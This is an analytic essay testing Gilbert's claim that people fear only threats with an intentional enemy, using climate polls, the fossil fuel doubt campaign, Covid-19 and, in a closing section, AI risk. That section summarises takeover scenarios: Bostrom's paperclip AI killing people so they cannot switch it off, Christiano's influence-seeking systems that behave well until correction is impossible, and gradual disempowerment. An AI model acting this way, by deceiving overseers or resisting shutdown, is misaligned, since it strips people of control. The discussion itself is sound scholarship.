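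The results also help separate the three kinds of calm. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and found that it was more negative in unusually cold or hot and humid weeks. This effect lasted even after five to ten years of such weather, long after people had stopped commenting on it. Moore and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal frog that stays in slowly heating water.

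People may post less about hot weeks even as they grow more worried about the climate, perhaps because the hot weeks keep coming. As a first check on this, Moore and colleagues compared belief in climate change across counties. They found that belief was correlated with recent temperatures relative to the moving baseline, even after controlling for how much each county had warmed since the 1980s, but they considered this result preliminary. It fits Weber's prediction that concern follows recent experience, although people can believe the climate is changing without worrying about it.

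News organisations accounted for less than 5 percent of the posts the researchers inspected, but editors who had tired of stories about heat could still have influenced what other people wrote about. The study also covers only average temperatures. Storms, droughts, fires and floods may be harder to get used to, so a warming climate could still produce sudden events that people notice.

### A lake that stops freezing

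People may also underestimate a slow change when all the evidence is in front of them. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed one group a chart of a town's temperatures and another group whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both records by giving them the same correlation with time. According to the preprint's abstract, 799 people took part in the main series of experiments.

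Those who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the research, they also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The researchers found a similar result when they used real lake and temperature records.

Memory can't explain this result, because nobody had to remember the weather of ten years earlier. People saw a gradual slope on a chart as less important than a lake that used to freeze and now mostly doesn't. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no record can look like a break between two periods even when the trend behind it is steady, which would fit Gilbert's claim that people react to sudden onset. *Informing the Boiling Frog* mentions emotional connection as another possible reason. People skate on frozen lakes and miss them when they no longer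 freeze, and that loss may affect them more than a number does.

If the impression of a sudden break is responsible, slow warming fails to alarm people partly because of how it is presented, and communicators can change that without exaggerating the facts or finding a villain. PreventionWeb's *how clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home* similarly concludes that people take climate impacts more seriously when they see them in black-and-white terms.

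Liu and colleagues asked people how large the impact was, but did not measure their anger or what they would be willing to do about it. Perceived impact and willingness to act may be linked. *Know Your Stripes*, a 2025 paper on coloured charts of global temperature, cites numerous studies in which people who saw a greater environmental risk were also more willing to act. These correlations are weak evidence that a better chart would change behaviour, since people who already care about the environment probably both see more risk and do more. Participants in an experiment are also asked to pay attention to the chart, unlike somebody who lives beside the lake and is thinking about something else.

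### Does climate change seem far away?

Psychologists who followed Trope and Liberman's theory used "psychological distance" to mean distance in time and space, difference from the people affected, and doubt about whether something will happen. Gilbert's immediacy covers only distance in time. A Dutch teenager may well expect to be alive in 2080 but imagine that the worst floods will happen in Bangladesh.

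Distance can explain weak action on climate change only if people see climate change as distant and would do more if it seemed closer. Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute disputed both claims in their review *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023). They concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them, and they found no consistent evidence that making it seem closer leads people to act.

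The conclusion about what people believe is a problem for Gilbert's third premise, that climate change lacks the four features. He wrote in 2006, when perhaps fewer people thought that warming had begun, though Akerlof's respondents already believed that they were experiencing it. A defender could say that people can agree in a survey that climate change is "happening now" without feeling an immediate threat, just as a smoker can sincerely believe that smoking is damaging his lungs today and still smoke. But if the only evidence of that feeling is that people act, the feeling can't also be used to explain why they act.

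The conclusion about action matters more for campaigners, many of whom have tried to make climate change feel close by showing people local damage. This might fail for several reasons. Someone who expects a flood in her street may spend her money on a flood barrier, which protects her house but does nothing for the climate. Another person may decide that it is too late. Distance can even be a reason to act for people mainly concerned about their grandchildren or poorer countries. A message about local damage could therefore prompt some people to act and discourage others, leaving little effect on average.

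These studies tested whether changing how close climate change seems affects what people do. Reading a paragraph about local flooding is a much weaker treatment than having water in the kitchen, and Gilbert's farmers had direct experience, so the findings do not show that immediacy is irrelevant to fear.

### How much slow onset could explain

Slow onset could explain most of why people don't become alarmed about the climate just by living in it. By Moore and colleagues' estimates, ordinary warming never departs far enough from recent weather to attract much attention. This would be true whether the cause was a hostile power, the oil industry or the sun, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether there is an enemy.

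Slowness explains much less about how people respond to changes they are told about. Nearly everything the public knows about long-term warming comes from scientists and the news, and a report can describe a century of change in one page. The results on lakes suggest that people may underrate a steady trend even when it is summarized for them, but a difference between two charts is far from enough to explain why governments did so little for decades. Shoppers also gave up spray cans to protect the ozone layer, even though the damage to it was gradual.

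None of these studies varied both the speed of a change and whether somebody intended it, so they can't show which matters more. An experiment could vary both using the example of the town that loses its water, with either a saboteur or a bottling company emptying the wells, in one night or over ten years. On the necessity reading, the residents would stay calm if the company emptied the wells, even overnight. On the contribution reading, the saboteur would alarm them more than the company would at either speed.

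In the case of the slow saboteur, the residents might notice nothing for ten years, or get used to shorter showers. But when someone found the hidden pipe, they would learn all at once that a person had been stealing their water the whole time. Discovering an enemy can therefore turn a slow harm into sudden news, and in that case Gilbert's first and fourth features would be very hard to tell apart.

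## Critics on public concern, culprits and the pandemic, 2010 to 2026

Gilbert, Sunstein and Weber all assumed that people were calm about climate change, but they disagreed about why. Early surveys supported this assumption. TIME's *The Battle Over Global Warming Is All in Your Head* reported a Pew Research Center poll in which 69 percent of Americans accepted that the earth was warming, but only one in four saw a major threat. According to State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University site, fewer than half of adults worldwide thought that global warming threatened them and their families. Both articles cited Gilbert to explain the lack of concern.

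### How worried people are

Later surveys are harder to reconcile with the idea that the public is generally unalarmed. Pew asks people in many countries whether climate change is a major threat to their country, a minor threat or no threat. Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025) report in *Global climate change as a threat* that in 2025 a median of 67 percent across 25 countries answered "major threat". Most people gave that answer in every country except Israel, Nigeria and the United States. About eight in ten did in Argentina, Brazil, France, Japan and South Korea.

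Gilbert described a response that he thought all humans had inherited, but most of his examples were American, and the United States is one of the less worried countries in the survey. Some of the calm he attributed to the brain may be specific to the United States.

Concern has not risen steadily. The share of Turks who saw a major threat grew from 47 percent in 2013 to 70 percent in 2025, but in many rich countries it fell after 2022, by 11 points in Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. Concern has also fallen in the United States, where the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University have asked about global warming since 2008. In September 2021, when worry was at a record high, 35 percent of Americans were "very worried", and for the first time a majority, 55 percent, thought that warming was already harming people in the country, Zhang reported for Truthout.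 In the April 2026 survey, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), those shares were 29 and 47 percent. Another 37 percent or so were "somewhat worried".

Average levels of concern conceal a wide political split. In Pew's 2025 survey, 84 percent of American liberals saw climate change as a major threat, compared with 20 percent of conservatives. In Germany, 78 percent of people who disliked the right-wing populist party AfD saw a major threat, compared with 25 percent of those who liked it. The theory of cultural cognition predicts such gaps. Gilbert told Santos in 2024 that people who deny warming were finally in a minority and that almost everyone was now on the same side. He was right that deniers were a minority, since only 16 percent of Americans in the 2026 survey thought that warming wasn't happening. But conservatives who accept that the planet is warming may still not see it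 as a great danger.

How much of this counts as alarm depends on the question asked. The World Risk Poll, a survey of more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories, asks about the threat from climate change over the next 20 years. No other risk in the poll has such a long horizon, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Hidden Consensus on Climate Change* (2026). Saying one is "very worried" or taking action is closer to alarm than rating a threat over 20 years. In the 2026 American survey, 26 percent said they had boycotted a company for opposing climate measures at least once in the past year, and 13 percent had considered moving house to avoid the effects of warming.

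Three in ten Americans are very worried about climate change, a large minority. Their alarm contradicts the necessity reading, that people need an enemy to become alarmed, unless they see an enemy behind climate change. It easily fits the contribution reading, that an enemy only adds to alarm.

### Worry that people keep to themselves

Many people are worried about global warming, but little has happened. One possible reason is that they don't know how many others feel the same. Our World in Data describes a study in which Andre and colleagues (2024) asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes. People guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would agree, and the average guess was too low in every country.

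According to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, the researchers also found that 86 percent of respondents thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more.

Andre and colleagues could check the income question against behaviour because an earlier American sample had answered it and also had the chance to donate to a climate charity. Those who said they would give 1 percent of their income donated 43 percent more than the others. The answers are therefore some guide to what people will do, but nobody in the global survey gave any money.

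People were also more willing to contribute if they thought that others would. For each extra percentage point of their compatriots that people expected to contribute, their own chance of saying yes was 0.46 points higher. The average guess was 26 points too low, so correcting it might raise willingness by 26 × 0.46, or about 12 points. This assumes that beliefs about others drive people's own willingness. Some of the influence probably runs the other way, because people tend to assume that others resemble them, so correcting the guess would probably achieve less.

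Willingness averaged 77 percent in the warmest fifth of countries and 64 percent in the coldest fifth, which fits Weber's view that people respond to damage they have experienced. It was also higher in poor countries than in rich ones, perhaps because people in rich countries use more fuel and so have more to give up.

The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a community where worry about global warming went unspoken. In *Living in Denial* (2011), she describes the winter of 2000–2001, which she spent in a rural community in western Norway that she calls Bygdaby. The first snow came two months late, ice fishing was impossible, and the ski industry had to pay for artificial snow. Newspapers linked the warm winter to global warming, yet Norgaard reports that residents didn't write to the papers about it, press politicians or cut down on fossil fuels. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*,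 she writes that people seemed informed and concerned but found the subject uncomfortable. One resident told her that people learn to live in one way and think in another.

Norgaard calls this socially organised denial. People know the facts in the abstract but keep them separate from daily life, and they do this together, through shared norms about what to discuss. A villager who raises global warming over coffee spoils the mood. If everyone avoids the subject for that reason, each can conclude that the others don't care.

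Bygdaby also fits poorly with Gilbert's claim that immediate threats alarm people. The villagers could see the damage to their winter and read an explanation in a newspaper, but they stayed quiet, unlike the farmers he described in 2019. However, a bad ski season is milder than a lost harvest, and one community in one winter can't show that silence prevented action.

Americans, too, say little about global warming. In the 2026 survey, 69 percent said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. Only 17 percent heard people they knew talk about it at least once a month, down from a peak of 25 percent, and the share who heard about it in the media that often had dropped from 57 to 39 percent. A worried person who seldom heard others mention it could easily think that hardly anyone else was worried.

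Gilbert gives good reasons to take this explanation seriously. He told Santos that people define normal as what everybody around them does, and that a sign in hotel rooms saying that most guests reuse their towels had worked better than threats or rewards. He also thought that many people who want to do something about the climate have no idea what they could usefully do. None of this depends on whether the threat has an enemy. But an attack may make other people's alarm easier to see, which Gilbert didn't mention. After September 2001 nobody had to guess whether other Americans were frightened, because everyone was talking about it.

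### Where climate change ranks against other worries

A defender of Gilbert can accept all these figures and reply that people will tell a pollster they are worried about almost anything, and that the test is whether they still care about climate change when something else competes for their attention. Rich recounts in *Losing Earth* that the political scientist Michael Glantz made a similar argument in 1979, when he said that democracies can't cope with the climate because no single crisis commands public interest for long.

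Pew's surveys allow a rough test, because they ask about several threats at once.

| Year | Countries surveyed | Climate change | Other threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26 | Top threat in 13 countries | Islamic State top in 8, cyberattacks in 4 |
| 2022 | 19 | Top overall, with 75% calling it a major threat | Infectious disease, inflation, cyberattacks and online misinformation all lower |
| 2025 | 25 | 67% | False information online 72%; the global economy and terrorism also above climate change |

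The reply fails for 2018. Islamic State was about as clear an enemy as there could be, with a flag, a leader and videos of its killings, yet TIME reported that more countries ranked climate change as the top threat. The reply also fails for 2022, according to The Dirt's *New Global Survey Climate Change Is the Top Threat* (2022). It does better for 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) found that false information, the economy and terrorism ranked highest and that concern about climate change had fallen. The drop from 75 to 67 percent is not an exact measure of the decline, because the set of countries changed between surveys.

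Threats with an enemy do not consistently rank above threats without one. Terrorism ranked below climate change in 2018 and above it in 2025. The condition of the global economy, a threat without an enemy, also ranked above climate change in 2025. If an enemy adds to worry, as the contribution reading holds, other influences on these rankings are large enough to hide the effect.

But Pew's respondents could call everything on the list a major threat without having to choose which one the government should spend money on. Ordinary expenses seem to be a large part of why Americans have less time for the climate. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), high prices, conflict in the Middle East and AI had pushed it into the background of the 2026 election year. More than half of Americans still considered it at least a moderately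 big problem, but only a quarter thought the world was equipped to deal with it. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) found in *Climate Change in the American Mind* that 78 percent of registered voters were worried about the price of petrol, in the same month as the survey in which 66 percent of American adults were worried about global warming.

The price of petrol competes with climate change for public concern. It is immediate and personal, and drivers see it on a large sign several times a week, so Gilbert's third feature explains people's worry about it rather well, though his first explains little of it. The two worries also conflict, because cheap petrol makes it easier to burn more. A voter who ranks the climate second to the cost of driving to work may be fairly alarmed about both.

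The reply is therefore right about the United States in 2026, but not in general. The low ranking there is better evidence that immediacy matters than that having an enemy does.

### Human nature or the oil industry

In 1981 Al Gore, then a 33-year-old congressman, wanted to hold a hearing on the greenhouse effect. Gore liked hearings with villains, victims and heroes, but his staff director, Tom Grumbly, objected that this one had no villains and asked who the victim was. Gore replied that everyone would be if nothing changed. The hearing went ahead, older members of Congress came and went, and that night's news covered a baseball strike and a butter surplus.

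The journalist Nathaniel Rich tells this story in *Losing Earth*, a history of climate politics from 1979 to 1989 that filled an issue of The New York Times Magazine in August 2018. Scientists already understood the main facts, oil companies had not yet begun to deny them in earnest, and many Republicans favoured action. Rich concluded that almost nothing had stood in the way "except ourselves". He thought that people will not give up comforts now to spare future generations, and that they have trained themselves, by culture or evolution, to put the long term out of their minds. His explanation is closest to Gilbert's third feature, but Grumbly, in his remark about villains, had described the first a quarter of a century before Gilbert did.

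The writer Naomi Klein objected to Rich's story within days, in *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not "Human Nature"* (Klein, 2018). She pointed out that fossil fuel companies had sat in on every major policy meeting in the story. If tobacco executives had helped to write a smoking ban and the ban had failed, she asked, would anyone decide that humans simply want to die? She also noted that leaders of poorer countries, who were human too, had been demanding binding action at the time.

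Klein agreed with Rich that the world had come close to acting in 1988, when Time magazine even named the endangered Earth "Planet of the Year" in place of its usual man of the year. In her account, the moment passed because it coincided with the triumph of a free-market movement hostile to the strict regulation of polluters and heavy public investment that the problem required. She attributed the failure to a rich minority that had a great deal to lose from such measures and the power to block them, rather than to people losing interest because of how their brains work.

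Rich's own account of how the decade ended supports her on one point. In November 1989, ministers from more than 60 countries met in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, most of them ready to accept a freeze on emissions. The American delegation, urged by the White House chief of staff John Sununu, got the commitment removed, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union went along. An inherited disregard for the future doesn't explain why the Swedes and the Dutch were more willing than the Americans to accept a freeze. But Sununu told Rich that the other leaders only wanted to look supportive without committing to anything expensive. If he was right, their willingness to sign is weak evidence that they cared more about the future.

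Klein's broader case against capitalism is weaker. She conceded that industrial socialism had also been a disaster for the environment. *The Citizen's Guide to Climate Success* counters her earlier book on the subject with Scandinavia and California, which are reducing their emissions without abolishing capitalism. Those cases don't rebut her narrower claim that blaming the brain leaves out whose interests inaction serves. She also thought that Rich's diagnosis left people without hope, because they can change an economic order but not their nature, though this is not evidence that he is wrong.

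Rich and Klein could both be partly right. According to one commentary in a round-up of reactions on RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, people are indeed short-sighted, but the fossil fuel industry and Republicans knew this and exploited it for thirty years.

### How companies organised doubt

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway had described the method in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The tobacco industry developed it to discredit the link between smoking and lung cancer, even though the industry's own research had shown since the 1950s how deadly cigarettes were. Fossil fuel companies and wealthy allies then paid for a similar campaign about the climate, according to *How to Win the New Climate War* (2020), which draws on their work. A company using this method only has to persuade the public that experts still disagree about whether its product is safe,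 since few people will make sacrifices to avoid a danger that may not exist.

Rich says little about industry in his main story but gives the details in an epilogue. In 1988, six weeks after the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that warming had begun, a manager at Exxon advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, helped set up a lobby, the Global Climate Coalition, and paid $2,000 for each original newspaper opinion piece. By late 1989, articles on climate change regularly included a caveat that many respected scientists were unconvinced. The coalition later spent $13 million on one advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol. Rich (2019) gave the industry's effort more space in the book based on his article.

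The coalition disbanded in 2002, but Exxon continued its campaign for about another five years. The campaign was still running when Gilbert asked why Americans weren't worried, but he didn't mention it. People who doubt that a danger is real have an obvious reason to be calm about it, whether or not an enemy is behind it. Even in 2026, a quarter of Americans believed that scientists disagreed a lot about whether warming was happening.

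The spending is some evidence against Gilbert's argument, since nobody would need to pay $13 million to keep people calm about a gas if the human brain were incapable of alarm about one. Gilbert's defenders could answer that the money was meant to defeat a treaty, not to soothe the public, or that it achieved so much only because people were hardly alarmed to begin with. The spending also can't fully explain why the Senate declared its opposition to Kyoto by 95 votes to none, because Sunstein's cost estimates would have given many of those senators a reason to vote that way without any advertising.

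### Whether a culprit is an enemy

Gilbert can answer anyone who names the oil companies as culprits that they, like the bottling company, profit from the harm without intending it.

It is easy to imagine a climate enemy with hostile intent, which Exxon did not have. In an essay published in 1968, before he became one of the first people to warn the White House about warming, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald described a future in which armies would use environmental catastrophe as a weapon. He thought a military power could cause drought and famine in other countries by releasing enough carbon dioxide.

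The distinction therefore holds for the warming but is much less secure for the campaign to spread doubt about it. Warming is a side effect of burning fuel, whereas the companies that paid for the campaign wanted people to believe something that their own scientists had reason to think was false. Deceiving people about a danger to their children breaks a long-standing moral rule, so anyone who knows about the campaign can find the second of Gilbert's features, moral offence, even though the first is missing.

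Ordinary people also distinguish less sharply than the definition does between an enemy and a culprit who knows about the harm and doesn't care. Knobe's indifferent chairman suggests that such a culprit provokes much of the blame that an enemy would. If climate change has had such culprits since at least 1989, the lack of a true enemy can explain only part of people's calm about it.

Only 43 percent of Americans in the 2026 survey considered global warming a moral issue, while 76 percent considered it an environmental one. Slightly more of them had rewarded a helpful company than had punished an obstructive one. This is a fairly mild response to a known deception, and it supports Gilbert's doubt that naming the head of Exxon had made anyone angrier. However, Gilbert and Klein disagree less than they seem to. Gilbert told Santos that many people have a deep financial interest in keeping fossil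 fuels in use, which is an argument about interests and power, although it doesn't require anyone to be evil.

The writer George Marshall thinks that people pick an enemy that suits their own side, even when a threat doesn't come with one. For *Don't Even Think About It* (2014), he talked to climate scientists, people who denounce them, environmentalists, and Tea Party activists in Texas, according to the chapter summaries in Gilchrist (2017). An environmentalist may see the enemy as an oil billionaire, while a Tea Party activist may see it as a government that uses the weather as an excuse to raise taxes.

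In *Talk of the Enemy*, Knight and Greenberg analysed how two Canadian organisations on opposite sides of the climate dispute, the Natural Resources Stewardship Project and DeSmogBlog, used their websites to frame each other as adversaries and try to discredit each other. Advocacy groups are not typical of the public, but these websites show that both sides presented their readers with an enemy.

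If Marshall is right, Gilbert's first feature depends on the person as well as the threat. Some people associate climate change with an enemy and others don't, and those who do disagree about who it is. This matters because an enemy directs alarm as well as adding to it. Someone who thinks that scientists invented warming to justify higher taxes has a vivid enemy, but may be very angry about the taxes rather than afraid of warming. So many people could associate climate change with an enemy without most of them being frightened about the climate. It is also hard to tell whether seeing an enemy causes the fear, because people who already fear warming have more reason to look for someone to blame.

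### A virus without an enemy

In 2006 Gilbert contrasted influenza, a respiratory virus, with anthrax. He was still making the general argument to Chang on 12 December 2019. Within four months, another respiratory virus had led governments across the world to close schools and businesses and tell people to stay at home.

| | Anthrax letters | Seasonal influenza | Covid-19, early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
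| Intentional enemy | Yes | No | No |
| Moral offence | Yes | No | Not from the virus, though people soon resented those who ignored the rules |
| Immediate | Yes | Yes, in winter | Yes |
| Sudden onset | Yes | Partly, since it returns every year | Yes |
| Reaction | Strong worry, in Gilbert's account | Little worry, in Gilbert's account | Emergency measures worldwide |

Covid-19 had two of the four features but lacked the one Gilbert put first. If the necessity reading were right, people would have been as unconcerned about Covid-19 as they are about influenza. They were more concerned, and I can't see a way to defend that reading.

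One attempt would be to say that officials acted on forecasts and everyone else obeyed the law, so that no alarm was needed. But the measures asked millions of households to change their habits almost overnight, and no police force could have made them all do it. People were also ahead of their governments. By 4 March 2020, before most countries had ordered anyone to stay at home, a joke was going round in which scientists advise people to wash their hands, and people respond by giving up flying, hoarding masks and working from home. (A joke is not a survey, but this one would have fallen flat if nobody had been behaving that way.)

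Gilbert's argument could also be defended by saying that people did see an enemy behind the pandemic, since some blamed the Chinese government and some suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. But an escape would have been an accident, and covering it up would have been wrong without being an attack. People also stayed at home in countries where few believed in a plot.

The comparison between influenza and Covid-19 further weakens Gilbert's argument. Neither involves an intentional enemy, so the lack of one can't be why people fear influenza so little. Covid-19 was new, no one had a vaccine or much immunity, and early on nobody knew how many people it would kill. Based on Slovic's research, one would expect people to fear such a hazard strongly. Covid-19 was also deadlier than an ordinary influenza season, so some of the extra alarm was reasonable even by the standard of probability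 and magnitude that Gilbert recommends.

Covid-19 is much weaker evidence about why climate change has not had the same effect. In Climate One's *COVID-19 and Climate* (2020), a discussion recorded on 24 March 2020, a psychologist at the College of Wooster said that many prominent people were talking about how scary the virus was, while few did so for the climate. The economics teacher Peter Atwater said that people had moved from thinking "us, everywhere, forever" to thinking "me, here, now". Protection was also simpler, because people who stayed away from a crowded room lowered their own risk that evening, whereas giving up a flight mostly helps strangers, later and by an imperceptible amount. Immediacy, sudden onset, prominent warnings and easy precautions all helped make the virus more alarming, and a single pandemic can't show how much each contributed.

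The pandemic doesn't count against the contribution reading, which never implied that people would ignore a natural plague. Testing that reading would require comparing Covid-19 with an otherwise identical pandemic that somebody had started on purpose. The experiments on harm magnification suggest that people would have been angrier about a deliberate release and might have thought the damage greater. It is less clear whether they would have been more careful about infection, since anger at whoever released a virus doesn't make people stay two metres apart.

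Alarm about the pandemic also faded without any change in who was responsible for it. Atwater worried in March 2020 that the virus had used up the energy people had been putting into the climate, but American worry about global warming reached a record high in September 2021, during the pandemic. By 2022, people in the 19 countries Pew surveyed were more likely to call climate change a major threat than to say the same of infectious disease, and by 2025 concern about disease had fallen further.

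Gilbert did not revise the example. In the 2024 interview he compared the deaths of September 2001 with deaths from influenza, said that people "hum along" when the flu kills ten times as many, and didn't mention Covid-19. Later in the interview he asked Santos to imagine that everyone learned tomorrow that they could never go outside again. He said people would riot and elect a new government. Less than four years earlier, governments had told much of the world to stay indoors at a few days' notice. The orders were temporary and there were protests, but most people obeyed because they were afraid of the virus.

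## The argument applied to gradual human disempowerment by AI, 2006 to 2026

Gilbert's essay quickly reached people who worried about AI. On 5 July 2006, three days after it appeared, James Hughes posted its full text to a mailing list on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). Just over an hour later, Tyler Emerson forwarded it to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Emerson wrote from an address at intelligence.org, now the domain of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of such AI. He added no comment, so his message is evidence that the essay circulated among these readers but not that it influenced them.

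Since then, hardly anyone seems to have applied Gilbert's argument to AI by name. Some writers compare slow AI catastrophes with climate change, but judging those catastrophes by his four features is mainly reasoning by analogy, and AI differs from the climate in several ways that matter to the analogy.

### From a hostile machine to a slow failure

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe include something like an enemy. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls these catastrophes "decisive", because a superintelligent machine destroys or permanently cripples humanity in one abrupt event. In a well-known example by Nick Bostrom, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people so that they can't switch it off. It intends their deaths as a means to its goal, though without malice, much as the executive in Ames and Fiske's study cost his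 employees money to make them work harder.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that things would probably not go wrong through a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. His alternative scenario depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes, but it can't easily count the crimes it prevents. Machine learning is good at reaching measurable goals because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever improves the score. A system used to lower the number of reported crimes might at first do so by reducing crime. Later, the easiest way to lower the number further may be to suppress complaints and hide police failures from the public.

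Christiano expected something similar to happen with company profits, investors' returns and laws that only seem to help voters. People would correct the early failures. But as the systems became more complex, people would need other automated systems to correct them, and those would pursue measurable goals too. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, so well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well. Any country that slowed down would also fall behind others.

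The threat in the second half of Christiano's post is closer to an enemy, because training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while doing so gains them more influence, and stop once people could no longer recover from the resulting failures, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Christiano feared that society might not respond without a clear warning, such as a medium-sized failure, which people may never see if they are good at fixing small ones. The availability heuristic makes this worse, because the public has fewer accidents to remember when engineers prevent them.

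Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a sudden, irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate permanently.

In her illustration, set in 2040, criminals break into household devices and bioterrorists use AI to develop pathogens. These people could alarm the public about their own part of the problem. But automation has also eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has spread in democracies and dictatorships alike. Catching every criminal would not bring back the jobs or end the surveillance, and the wider collapse comes from the way all the harms interact.

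### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could replace humans step by step in the economy, culture and the state until humans permanently lose their influence. This catastrophe would need no villain at any stage and no coordinated seizure of power. These systems serve people partly because people openly steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people.

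People are both the workers and the customers in an economy. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A café sells coffee because people want it and can pay, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that kept its human staff on principle would probably lose business to one that didn't. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI might soon have, which would make them even easier to replace.

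Ideas and customs have needed people too. Harmful ones can spread, but a custom that ruins the community practising it tends to disappear with it. Once AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could spread without human followers, and this limit on the harm it did to people would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and those models, even ones from other companies, could easily fall into the same character.

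States depend on their citizens for taxes, work and obedience. Suppose a government collects $90 of every $100 in tax from people's wages and spending. If it neglects the schools, it loses revenue when badly taught children grow up and earn less. If AI companies pay the $90 instead, it loses very little revenue by neglecting the schools. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to attack a crowd, but automated forces might obey it, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

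Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This is only suggestive evidence. Norway has a lot of oil and a responsive government, although it was a democracy before it found the oil. Even the most autocratic oil state still needs human soldiers.

A healthy system may not correct a failing one. For instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that have profited from replacing people can also weaken the laws and attitudes that might restrain them by spending some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did.

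Much of the argument depends on how well voting would protect people once their labour had lost its value. Pensioners do little paid work, and many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a society that still depends on human work, and that its officials and soldiers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether elections would protect people as well in a state that could function without human workers, officials or soldiers.

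The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but puts less weight on taxes and more on people's ability to rebel or to stop working. He also says the scenario doesn't require AI systems to disobey anyone, misunderstand their instructions, turn on people or collude against them.

### How the scenario scores on Gilbert's features

| Feature | Climate change | Hostile takeover by AI | Gradual disempowerment |
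|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional enemy | No | Yes | No |
| Moral offence | For some people | Yes | In parts, such as romantic relationships with AI |
| Immediacy | Increasingly | Not yet | For lost jobs, but hardly for lost influence |
| Sudden onset | No | Yes | Not for society as a whole |

In this scenario, people can lose their influence without anyone intending it. A company might adopt AI to cut costs, a general to strengthen an army, and a lonely man to have someone to talk to. The loss is a side effect that many of the people contributing to it wouldn't foresee.

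Unlike atmospheric chemistry, gradual disempowerment involves sex, one of Gilbert's examples of a subject with moral rules. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some people are trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI, which implies that the stigma exists. But the parts of disempowerment that offend people may not be the ones that matter most. Someone disgusted by chatbot girlfriends may not object to an AI that sets interest rates, though the second takes far more influence away from humans.

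If employment in a country falls by 1 percent a year, the change is slow for the country but immediate, sudden and personal for an illustrator who loses her job on Friday. She is in the same position as Gilbert's farmers with ruined crops. But she is alarmed about her income, and if the government replaces it she may well calm down, even though, on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, she now depends on the state more than before. A measure that ends the alarm could therefore leave the disempowerment in place or deepen it.

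Gilbert wrote that if President Bush could spend a single day in 2056, he would come back prepared to do anything to stop global warming. The thought experiment works differently for AI, because a day in a gradually disempowered 2056 might reassure him. In the milder version of the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime and petty corruption are lower, public services work better and the economy is growing fast. To see the problem, the president would have to ask who was making the decisions and whether anyone could still overrule them. People struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities only in the more extreme version, where AI systems outcompete them for resources. None of Gilbert's four features covers a danger that looks like progress, which may be harder to fear than one that is merely slow.

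If a threat must have an intentional enemy to alarm people, gradual disempowerment should alarm nobody. The public reactions to spray cans and Covid-19 give little reason to believe that. If an intentional enemy only adds to the alarm, people should be less alarmed by gradual disempowerment than by a hostile takeover with the same result, which surveys and experiments can test.

### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

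Unlike carbon dioxide, AI can hold a conversation. People already attribute intelligence, empathy and even sentience to it, according to research cited by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, and many feel threatened when it enters areas of life they had thought of as purely human. If Gilbert is right that people are obsessed with what others want and plan, they may see an enemy in a system that has no hostile intent, particularly one that behaves like Sydney.

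But an apparent agent can also be lovable. Jedlička describes a study in which children bonded strongly within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but didn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Seeing AI as a kind of person could therefore lower alarm about it, a possibility that doesn't arise with terrorists.

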